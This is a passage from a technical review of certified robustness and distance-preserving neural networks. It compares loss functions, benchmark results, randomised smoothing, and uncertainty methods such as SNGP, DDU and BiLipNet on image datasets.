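where the sum runs over the wrong classes and mⱼ is the offset for class j. The offsets change from image to image. According to Brau and colleagues, EMMA demands the large radius against the rival that is actually close, whereas a uniform offset demands it against every class. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with this loss. On ImageNet, they set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify.

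### Logit annealing

Another approach subtracts γ · max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy to reward wide margins, where γ sets the strength of the reward. Lai and colleagues object that the incentive to widen the margin stays just as strong when the margin is already wide. The reward also stops abruptly at M = 0, so it does nothing for misclassified images. They argue that a bounded network has limited capacity, and that extra margin on easy images uses up capacity that harder images need.

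Their logit annealing loss, which they used for their BRONet models, is

−t · (1 − q)^β · log q,

with q, t and u as in the AOL loss. They set t = 0.75, u = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − q)^β shrinks the loss on images that already have a wide margin. For two classes, the factor is 0.65 at a margin of 0.2, 0.31 at a margin of 1, and 0.03 at a margin of 2. With β = 0 the formula is the AOL loss again.

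Logit annealing brings modest gains. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, it raised the CRA at 108/255 from 29.2% with plain cross-entropy to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%. On the larger BRONet, it raised the CRA by 0.4 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, the CRA at 108/255 rose from 17.5% to 19.6%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly.

The argument about capacity is doubtful for CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a fully connected AOL network for 3,000 passes through the data, without the usual random crops and flips. The network could fit the training images with wide margins, since its CRA on them was almost perfect even at radius 1, but its CRA on new images was far lower.

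### Benchmark results

The table shows CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues collected. The generated images come from diffusion models, which make new images similar to the training set's by gradually removing noise.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
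| SLL | 236M | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among networks trained without generated images, the older AOL and SLL networks still lead at the largest radius. For AOL, the loss is a likely reason, since its offset sets a target radius of 1, more than twice the largest in the table. A single column is therefore weak evidence of which layers are better.

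The best LipNeXt model's clean accuracy is almost as high as that of an ordinary convolutional network, which reached 94% in Prach and Lampert's experiments, though without generated images. The loss is now mostly in certified accuracy. At a radius of 108/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 37 points below its clean accuracy.

ImageNet is harder. A LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and a CRA of 41.2% at 36/255. For radius 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model of the same size with a larger target, and it reached 41.0% clean accuracy and a CRA of 22.4%. Training for a radius seven times as large thus lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Even so, the best earlier bounded network in their comparison had a CRA of only 14.2% at radius 1. These scores date from January 2026 and appear to be the highest so far for bounded networks.

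### Why wide margins cost accuracy

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the architecture. Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but unknown rule determines the label from them. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign always equals the label.

An ordinary classifier can be right every time by reading the sign of the tiny coordinate, but a small perturbation can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule instead. The rule is an arbitrary list of 2^(d−1) answers, and each training example gives at most one of them. With n examples and d about 7 larger than log₂ n, the training set covers at most 1/64 of the list. No learning method can then average more than 51% robust accuracy over all possible rules, although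 a perfect robust classifier exists for each one.

CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same property. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of 3,072 components left only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. When they put back the first 16 components, the ordinary network reached 86%, but a 1-Lipschitz network had a CRA of only 35%, compared with 62% on complete images.

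Ordinary networks can therefore get much of their accuracy from faint patterns that a small perturbation could erase. Training for a wide margin keeps a network from relying on those patterns. The remaining patterns may be enough for a robust classifier, but learning one takes more examples.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't intrinsic to image classification, because the classes in common datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to achieve both. Its measurements cover only the images in those datasets. Prach and Lampert agree that such classifiers should exist, since people recognise these pictures despite small changes. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from learning with too little data.

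### Larger models and more data

Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 to test how the amount of data affects the CRA. When they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of passes, so the total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

They suggest a reason for this pattern. If only a few nearby training images affect the prediction for a test image, the chance that a new training image is one of them falls as 1/n. The sum of those chances grows with the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the training set brings the same gain. They also show that copying the label of the nearest training image would be robust given enough data. But for CIFAR-10 they estimate that bringing the nearest neighbour to within a distance of about 1 would take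 at least 10³¹ images.

Generated images are a cheaper way to get more data. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added them to the training data for several existing methods and improved every method. A network with LOT layers reached a CRA of 69.05% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, 3.95 percentage points above the previous best. On CIFAR-100, a GloRo network's CRA rose from 36.4% to 38.9%.

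Later results suggest that a generated image improves CRA less than a real one does, at least at higher scores. Lai and colleagues added four million generated images to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10, the equivalent of doubling the training set more than six times. BRONet's CRA at 36/255 rose by 7.7 points, or about 1.2 points per doubling. The comparison is rough because they also changed some training settings and the gains per doubling were bound to shrink as the CRA rose.

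*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) found that generated images are easier to classify on average, and proposes that they help by letting the network concentrate on a robust boundary instead of on a few hard cases. Training on generated images alone led to overfitting and lowered the score.

The effect of model size also depends on the training data. In the benchmark table, going from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered its CRA at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which margins keep growing on the training images but shrink on new ones. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters improved every score.

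ImageNet has far more real images, and larger models helped there without generated ones. On a subset with 400 classes, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide, which gives it about 16 times as many parameters, and the CRA at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, as going from 8 to 64 layers raised the CRA from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers brought no further gain.

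Even on ImageNet, generated images can partly make up for a smaller model. An 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with two million generated images reached a CRA of 40.7% at 36/255, half a point below the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. Its clean accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 57.0% for LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues did not report a LipNeXt model trained with generated images on ImageNet, so the gains from generated images and larger models may add up.

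### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee without constraining the network. It makes noisy copies of an input by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, then takes the majority vote of the network's predictions on them. Moving the input by much less than σ barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so the vote shares can't change much either.

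Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz bound. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets a certain label, and let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. Then Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, whatever network casts the votes. If the two most likely labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified radius is

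(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The factor is 2 here, not √2, because the bound applies to each label separately and the two scores don't share one budget.

The network can't compute p_A exactly, so it estimates it from a sample of votes. If σ is 0.5 and all other votes go to a single rival class, a radius of 1 requires p_A to be at least 97.7%. About 300 unanimous votes establish this with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the same radius requires 99.997%, which takes about 218,000 unanimous votes. More noise makes large radii easier to certify but obscures more of the image, so σ has much the same trade-off as the temperature in a margin loss.

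Hu and colleagues report that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. They also report that existing methods usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but they consider this too high for security-critical uses.

Comparing scores is harder. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* lists 2019 smoothing results on CIFAR-10 of 61% CRA at radius 0.25 and 22% at radius 1. In 2022, the largest AOL network reached 23.7% at radius 1, and the small one reached 30.8% with a larger offset. But newer smoothing methods score higher by using diffusion models to remove the noise before classifying, so the 2019 scores are a historical baseline.

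On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues chose radius 1 because it is common in work on smoothing, but they compared LipNeXt only with other bounded networks. Their 22.4% is therefore a clear advance for bounded networks but not evidence that they have caught up with smoothing at that radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) names both approaches as the current leaders for Euclidean perturbations, without ranking them.

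### Adversarial training and its different yardstick

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is robust, so researchers estimate its robust accuracy by attacking it. This estimate is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack can only lower it, whereas certified robust accuracy (CRA) is a lower bound.

Running attacks on a bounded network gives both bounds at once. Lai and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on a medium-sized BRONet with 81.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10:

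| Radius | CRA | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns. The columns differ by 22 points at the largest radius, so many images may be robust without being certified.

Published scores for adversarial training usually measure robustness to changes limited per number, typically to 8/255, rather than by Euclidean length. Every number can change by that much at once. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 36/255. Robustness to changes of 8/255 per number guarantees only a Euclidean radius of 8/255, less than a quarter of 36/255, so the two kinds of results are not interchangeable.

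The large BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy under attacks that changed each input value by at most 2/255, but only 21.0% when the limit was 8/255. Adversarial training is also limited by data and computation. The best adversarially trained model that Brau and colleagues cite reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks limited by the largest change to any input value. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They projected that reaching the plateau of about 90% robust accuracy would take around 10³⁰ operations.

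### What small radii leave out

Every certificate in the benchmarks covers a small Euclidean ball around one image, and many harmless changes fall far outside it. For example, if a 32×32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes a column of 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, so 96 values change by 1. The Euclidean distance is √96, or about 9.8, which is 23 times the radius of 108/255. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves nearly all its edges, so it can produce similarly large distances.

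A larger radius would not solve this, because a Euclidean ball big enough to contain that shifted edge also contains every image made by changing up to 32 pixels from black to white. That is enough to add the bar that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, and no accurate classifier can assign both the same label. Guarantees for rotations require a distance under which a small rotation is a small change.

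Text has the same problem. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate based on the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It needs only one run of the network and guarantees that the label stays the same for up to a certain number of edits. But the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. If each edit changes one character, replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits, while replacing "good" with "bad" takes three. In a film review, the first change should not affect the label, but the second may well reverse it. A radius large enough to include the change from "film" to "movie" would also force the classifier to keep the same label when "good" becomes "bad".

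## Layers that preserve distances between inputs

A 1-Lipschitz layer can map different inputs to the same point. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0) sends both (3, 0) and (3, 100) to (3, 0). Distance-preserving layers prevent this by limiting how much a distance can shrink.

### Feature collapse

A classifier's features are the numbers that its last hidden layer passes to the output layer. Feature collapse occurs when clearly different inputs get the same or nearly the same features. This does little harm to accuracy if the inputs belong to the same class, but it causes problems with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data.

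*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) gives the example of a mouse shown to a network that has only learned to distinguish dogs from cats. The features of the mouse and a cat are far apart in the earlier layers but nearly the same in the last hidden layer, and the network classifies the mouse as a cat with high confidence. The output layer receives only those last features, so it can't give the mouse a lower confidence than it gives a real cat.

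Cross-entropy rewards large logits, so ordinary training stretches the features along the few directions that separate the classes. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) argue that the network then becomes insensitive to changes in other directions, which may be the ones that mark an input as unfamiliar.

An ordinary output layer would be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs even without feature collapse. Suppose the logits for two classes are h and −h, where h is the only feature, and all training inputs have h between −2 and 2. An input with h = 50 is far from every training example, but the model gives one class a probability of almost 100%, because confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary at h = 0. Recognising unfamiliar inputs therefore requires both features that keep them far from the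 training data and an output layer whose confidence falls as that distance grows.

### The two-sided bound

A map f is distance-preserving, or bi-Lipschitz, if there are positive numbers a and b such that for every pair of inputs x and y

a · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − y‖.

The right-hand inequality is the usual Lipschitz bound. The left-hand one prevents collapse, because inputs at distance d have outputs at least a · d apart. If a and b are both 1, f is an isometry. The only isometries of Euclidean space are rotations, reflections, shifts and combinations of these, so a network made only of isometries could not bend a decision boundary, and useful layers need a to be less than b.

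A skip connection provides both bounds if the part it bypasses is weak enough. Let f(x) = x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, and α is below 1. The difference between two outputs is

f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).

The second term is at most α‖x − y‖ long. If it points the same way as x − y, the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + α. If it points the opposite way, it can cancel at most a share α of the distance. So

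(1 − α) · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖x − y‖.

With g(x) = −x/2, the block halves every distance, which is the lower limit for α = 0.5. An appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the lower factor as 1/(1 + α), or 0.67 here, which this example contradicts. At α = 1 the guarantee fails, because with g(x) = −x the block sends every input to zero.

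The lower bound in the proof comes from the unchanged copy of x. Spectral normalisation alone doesn't give one, because it doesn't stop the smaller singular values from shrinking to zero.

### What happens with depth

The factors multiply from block to block, as in the product bound. Ten blocks with α = 0.5 can multiply a distance by as little as 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, or as much as 1.5¹⁰, about 58. The network keeps distinct inputs distinct, but it may bring two inputs at distance 10 to within 0.01 of each other.

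An upper factor of 58 is also too large for useful certificates. If the last layer is 1-Lipschitz, a margin of 0.7 would certify a radius of only 0.0086, compared with 0.49 for a 1-Lipschitz network. Dividing each block's output by 1.5 would reduce the upper factor to 1, but the lower factor would fall to 1/59,049.

The upper factor is 59,049 times the lower one. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) calls this ratio the distortion. Rescaling a network doesn't change it. A smaller α reduces the distortion, but it also pushes every block towards the identity, which limits what each block can compute. With α = 0.05, ten blocks keep distances between 0.60 and 1.63 times their original size.

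### Why preserving gradients is not enough

A network can preserve the length of every gradient without preserving distances between inputs. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances, but the activations between them can map different inputs to the same output. The absolute value maps both 3 and −3 to 3. MaxMin sorts both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0), so a distance of √2 becomes 0.

Activations such as MaxMin act as isometries near almost every input, but they can map distant inputs close together, just as folding a sheet of paper preserves lengths along the paper but brings distant points together. A network of orthogonal layers and MaxMin can therefore have large certified radii and still map an unfamiliar input to the same output as a familiar one.

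Some layers with skip connections also fold. For example, the single-neuron convex potential layer computes −|x|. The part it adds to x, −2 · ReLU(x), has Lipschitz constant 2, so the proof above doesn't apply.

### SNGP step by step

The best-known method built on the two-sided bound is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They argue that if an input is outside the region covered by the training data and could have any label, giving every class the same probability minimises the worst-case loss. The ideal classifier blends this uniform prediction with its usual one according to how likely the input is to come from that region, so it needs some measure of the input's distance from the training data.

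SNGP makes two changes to an ordinary residual network, which is built from blocks with skip connections. One is to use a looser version of spectral normalisation in the hidden layers, which scales a weight matrix down only if its estimated norm exceeds a chosen limit c. For a block with one weight matrix and ReLU, c serves as α.

The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares a new input with the training inputs and returns a prediction and a variance. It measures the similarity of two feature vectors at distance d by

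k = exp(−d²/2).

With a single training example and no noise, the variance at a new input is 1 − k² = 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0 at the training example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. If collapse gave an unfamiliar input the same features as the training example, its variance would also be 0. The guaranteed lower bound may not help much. After ten blocks with α = 0.5, an input at distance 10 from the training example could have a variance of only 0.0001.

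An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with a row and column for every training example, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP approximates it in four steps:

1. It multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix, adds random shifts, and takes cosines, which gives 1,024 new numbers. The inner product of two such lists approximates the similarity k.
2. It computes the logits as a weighted sum of these numbers and trains the weights together with the rest of the network.
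3. During the last pass through the training data, it adds up a 1,024×1,024 matrix that records which directions the training examples cover, and inverts it once.
4. For a new input, it uses the inverse to compute a variance, which is large in directions that few training examples covered.

The 2022 version then divides the logits by √(1 + (π/8) · variance) before applying softmax. With two classes whose logits differ by 4, the confidence is 98% at a variance of 0 and 88% at a variance of 8. Far from all training data, the logits of an exact Gaussian process also go to zero, so the classes get equal probabilities. SNGP only approximates this behaviour because its cosines repeat.

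### How SNGP performed

Liu and colleagues' 2022 results come from Wide ResNet-28-10, an old convolutional network, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for judging current performance. The ensemble averages ten separately trained networks. Corrupted images have added noise, blur or similar damage. The last column measures how well the model's confidence separates its own test images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random SVHN image gets a lower confidence than a random image from the model's own test set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

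| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted images | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian process layer only | 95.8% | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 96.4% | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.947 |
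| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 | Spectral normalisation only | 80.5% | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian process layer only | 80.3% | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.812 |

SNGP was much better calibrated than the plain network at almost the same accuracy. It also recognised house numbers better than the ensemble did, although the ensemble was more accurate. In the 2020 experiments, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.1 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, the 2022 version had an expected calibration error of 0.013, compared with 0.032 for a plain ResNet-50 and 0.017 for an ensemble.

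But in the table, spectral normalisation adds little. The Gaussian process layer alone does about as well as full SNGP, and spectral normalisation alone does about as well as using neither. In the 2020 results, by contrast, adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process layer cut the ECE from 0.064 to 0.025 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.175 to 0.090 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The difference may be due to the amplitude of the similarity function, which the 2022 version tunes on held-out data. Liu and colleagues point out that tuning the amplitude works much like temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one tuned number. Some of the gain in calibration may therefore come from rescaling, and their comparison doesn't include a plain network with temperature scaling. The better detection of house numbers is harder to explain this way, since they found that the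 amplitude had little effect on detection.

Spectral normalisation mattered more outside image classification. One test used BERT, a language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 services and detect requests that fit none of them. The ECE was 0.024 for the plain model, 0.075 with only the Gaussian process layer, and 0.014 with SNGP. The AUROC for out-of-scope requests was 0.897, 0.941 and 0.969 respectively. On bacterial DNA, spectral normalisation alone lowered the ECE from 0.049 to 0.025, and SNGP lowered it to 0.019. The AUROC for unknown bacteria remained poor, at 0.640 for the plain network and 0.672 for SNGP.

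### DUQ, DUE and DDU

DUQ, from 2020, is one of three related methods that combine regularised features with other ways of measuring distance. It keeps a centre for each class and uses the distance from the features to the nearest centre as its uncertainty. To discourage collapse, it penalises the gradient with respect to the input for being larger or smaller than a fixed size. Training is slow because it requires differentiating that gradient again. In the 2020 SNGP paper, Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.7% and an ECE of 0.034 for DUQ on CIFAR-10, both slightly worse than the plain network's 96.0% and 0.023. They argue that in a residual network the penalty can push the blocks towards the identity.

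DUE keeps SNGP's spectral normalisation but approximates the Gaussian process with a limited set of representative points instead of random cosines.

DDU, introduced in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training with spectral normalisation, it fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. DDU treats a new input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these distributions. It uses the softmax probabilities to measure the ambiguity of familiar inputs, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. More training data near an unfamiliar input would make it familiar, but would not resolve this kind of ambiguity.

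### BiLipNet and the cost of certified bounds

None of these methods has a two-sided bound that holds in practice. SNGP's networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs and can raise its Lipschitz constant, and users tune c for performance.

BiLipNet, the design by Wang and colleagues, does certify both bounds. The proof for x + g(x) limits only the size of g, so it has to assume that g pulls directly against x. That can be far too pessimistic. The function g(x) = 5x has Lipschitz constant 5, yet x + 5x = 6x collapses nothing. BiLipNet's layers have the form

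F(x) = μx + H(x),

where H may be large but never pulls backwards. If the input moves by d, the change in H(x) has a non-negative inner product with d. The output therefore moves at least μ‖d‖ in the direction of d, whatever else H does. Wang and colleagues guarantee this property, along with an upper bound ν, by building the weights from a Cayley transform. Their proof uses the same condition on the activation's slope as LipSDP. Orthogonal layers between these layers mix the coordinates without adding distortion.

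They compared BiLipNet with a version of SNGP that had no batch normalisation and kept α below 1. In both networks, the certified bounds covered groups of four blocks, with factors of (1 − α)⁴ and (1 + α)⁴. Each cell shows accuracy, with the ECE in brackets.

| α | SNGP, CIFAR-10 | BiLipNet, CIFAR-10 | SNGP, CIFAR-100 | BiLipNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76.7% (0.057) | 86.2% (0.020) | 36.9% (0.131) | 51.0% (0.230) |
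| 0.65 | 72.5% (0.058) | 86.7% (0.015) | 33.0% (0.117) | 55.2% (0.225) |
| 0.35 | 62.7% (0.069) | 84.5% (0.010) | 26.5% (0.101) | 54.4% (0.194) |

The distortion of each group can reach 2.3 million for α = 0.95, but is at most 18.6 for α = 0.35. BiLipNet with α = 0.35 is still more accurate than SNGP with α = 0.95, so much of SNGP's loss in accuracy comes from its crude way of enforcing the bound. On CIFAR-100, however, BiLipNet's confidence differs from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, a larger gap than SNGP's.

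Certification still substantially reduces accuracy for both designs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the standard SNGP, with batch normalisation and no valid bound, reached 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% on CIFAR-100. BiLipNet's best results are 9 and 25 points lower, although the training set-ups may differ in other ways.

### Networks that shrink the image

Smith and colleagues found a more basic gap between the theory and the networks people use. They proved that no map from n numbers to fewer than n numbers can be bi-Lipschitz on the whole input space, but image classifiers reduce the number of values, typically by keeping only every second pixel in each direction at several points in the network.

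A linear map to fewer dimensions can't have a positive lower factor, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns sends some direction to zero. For a smooth non-linear map to fewer dimensions, the derivative sends some direction to zero at every point, but that direction may change as the input moves. Suppose the input follows it in steps of length 0.001. Each step changes the output by about 0.000001, up to a constant. After 1,000 steps that don't double back, the input has moved about 1, but the output has moved only about 0.001. Smaller steps over the same distance make the output change as small as desired, so no positive lower factor can hold.

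The theorem covers all possible inputs, most of which look like static, so it doesn't rule out a network that preserves distances between the inputs it is likely to receive. Goldenberg, Schram and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions*. They used the singular value decomposition to find the 64 perpendicular patterns that captured most of the variation in electrical signals from a simulation of particle accelerator equipment. Every signal had a length of at least 39.1, and reducing it to 64 numbers, one per pattern, shortened it by at most about 0.015. This also preserved distances between signals much better than a spectrally normalised layer did. The method works because the signals are highly repetitive, but the fixed projection can't distinguish an unfamiliar signal from a familiar one if they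 differ only in the patterns it discards.

The methods also use looser constraints than the theory requires. Smith and colleagues report that earlier work typically set the limit on the spectral norm between 3 and 6, because this gave better results than a limit below 1. At 3, the lower factor 1 − α would be −2, which guarantees nothing. A block may still preserve distances when α is above 1, as the example g(x) = 5x shows, but no theorem ensures it.

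### A frequency-based explanation

Smith and colleagues offer another reason the methods might work. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes. Dropping every second pixel destroys only the fine patterns. For example, the rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both become (1, 1), but rows that differ by a gradual change from dark to light remain different. Since broad patterns contain most of the energy in natural images, preserving them may be enough.

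A residual block with α below 1 provably keeps a lower bound on distances between the broad parts of two images, provided that broad patterns dominate the difference between the images. For a whole network, this condition must hold at every intermediate layer. It often fails on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, where broad patterns dominated in 86% of cases at the input but only 18% to 54% at the layers after it.

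Its conclusion held up better. With α below 1, Smith and colleagues found no case in which a block's added part g stretched the broad difference between two images. With limits of 3 to 9, at least 85% of cases still passed the check at every layer. But networks without spectral normalisation also passed in at least 86% of cases. Residual networks therefore generally pass this check, so passing it can explain only a small part of any benefit from constraining them.

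Smith and colleagues also found collapsed pairs by deliberately searching for them. They started from an image and took random steps, removing from each step the part that would change the distance between the new features and the original ones. The image ended up far from the original, but its features barely changed. The search succeeded even when they restricted it to broad patterns. It stopped finding such broad changes only when they filtered out the fine patterns after every block, which greatly reduced accuracy.

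### Tests under distribution shift

Telling house numbers apart from photographs of animals and vehicles is easier than judging how far to trust a prediction on a slightly foggy photograph. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether uncertainty tracks a model's performance as its inputs gradually change. They compared DUQ, SNGP, DDU and other methods with ensembles on corrupted images and on labelling every pixel of street scenes, some of them from a driving simulator.

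The methods scaled to these tasks and detected unfamiliar inputs well, but Postels and colleagues found them poorly calibrated under distribution shift. For some methods, regularisation strength was only weakly related to detection or calibration. If preventing collapse were the main cause of the good results, stronger regularisation should have had a clearer effect.

This appears to conflict with SNGP's low ECE on corrupted images. Postels and colleagues state that Liu and colleagues checked calibration only on familiar data, but the 2020 tables include corrupted images. The measures also differ, since ECE compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, while Postels and colleagues tested how well a separate uncertainty score tracks performance. A method can have low ECE even if its uncertainty score tracks performance poorly.

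*Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (Willette, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers that learn new classes from one or five examples each. Adding spectral normalisation changed the ECE on unfamiliar classes by less than one percentage point in all six tests. SNGP lowered the ECE in five of the six, by up to 7.4 points, but the ECE remained between 34% and 77%. There were too few examples to estimate how each class's features vary, so preserving distances better helped little.

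### Using a layer that has not collapsed

More recent work doesn't constrain the network. Jimenez and Katzfuss take a trained classifier and look for an earlier layer where the features haven't collapsed. For each layer, they divide the variance within classes by the total variance, and they count a ratio below 0.2 as collapse. Among the remaining layers, they choose the one where assigning each input to the nearest class average gives the highest accuracy. They then compress that layer's output and fit a Gaussian process or a similar model to it.

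The approach matched or beat methods that retrain the network with spectral normalisation, both at detecting unfamiliar inputs and in the quality of its uncertainty estimates on familiar ones. It also works on networks without skip connections, such as VGG16, which performed as well as a ResNet18 trained with spectral normalisation. The variance ratio is an average over known classes, so it gives no guarantee about any particular unfamiliar input. But the result suggests that the middle layers of an unconstrained network often retain the information needed to recognise such inputs.

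*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training loss that pulls each class's features towards a common centre, makes out-of-distribution detection worse, which supports the concern about collapse. Its best results came from measuring distances to the classes in features at several scales. Together, the later results support avoiding collapsed features more strongly than they support enforcing a two-sided bound.

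### When pixel distance does not follow meaning

A lower bound also keeps apart inputs that a classifier should treat alike. Moving a sharp edge sideways by one pixel can change a small photograph by a distance of 9.8. If the lower factor is 0.5, the two versions' features must be at least 4.9 apart. About 5% of CIFAR-10 images have an image of another class within a distance of 4.58. A network that preserved pixel distances would therefore place the shifted photograph farther from the original than some images of other classes.

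Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation is "both impossible and likely undesirable", but argue that bounds on pixel distance still imply looser bounds on distance in meaning. If the upper factor for pixel distance is 1.5, the upper factor for meaning is 150 for two images whose difference in meaning is a hundredth of their pixel distance. For two images that mean exactly the same, no finite factor exists. Text has the opposite problem, since adding the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning. The implied bounds are therefore weakest where distance in pixels or words differs most from distance in meaning.

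The detection results are consistent with this. SNGP's advantage was clearest for house numbers, which look very different from the training images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images, which are similar photographs of other things, was 0.893 for the plain network, 0.902 for SNGP and 0.914 for the ensemble. In the reverse test, SNGP scored 0.798 and the plain network 0.795.

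Data augmentation can teach a network which changes matter. AugMix, for example, trains on altered copies of each image that keep the same label. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AugMix lowered the plain network's ECE from 0.153 to 0.035, compared with 0.099 for SNGP, and combining the two lowered it to 0.026. On CIFAR-100, SNGP did better, with 0.060 against 0.131 for AugMix, and combining them brought no gain over SNGP alone. This test also favors AugMix, because the corruptions resemble the alterations it trains on. For data such as DNA sequences, it is much harder to say which alterations leave the label unchanged.

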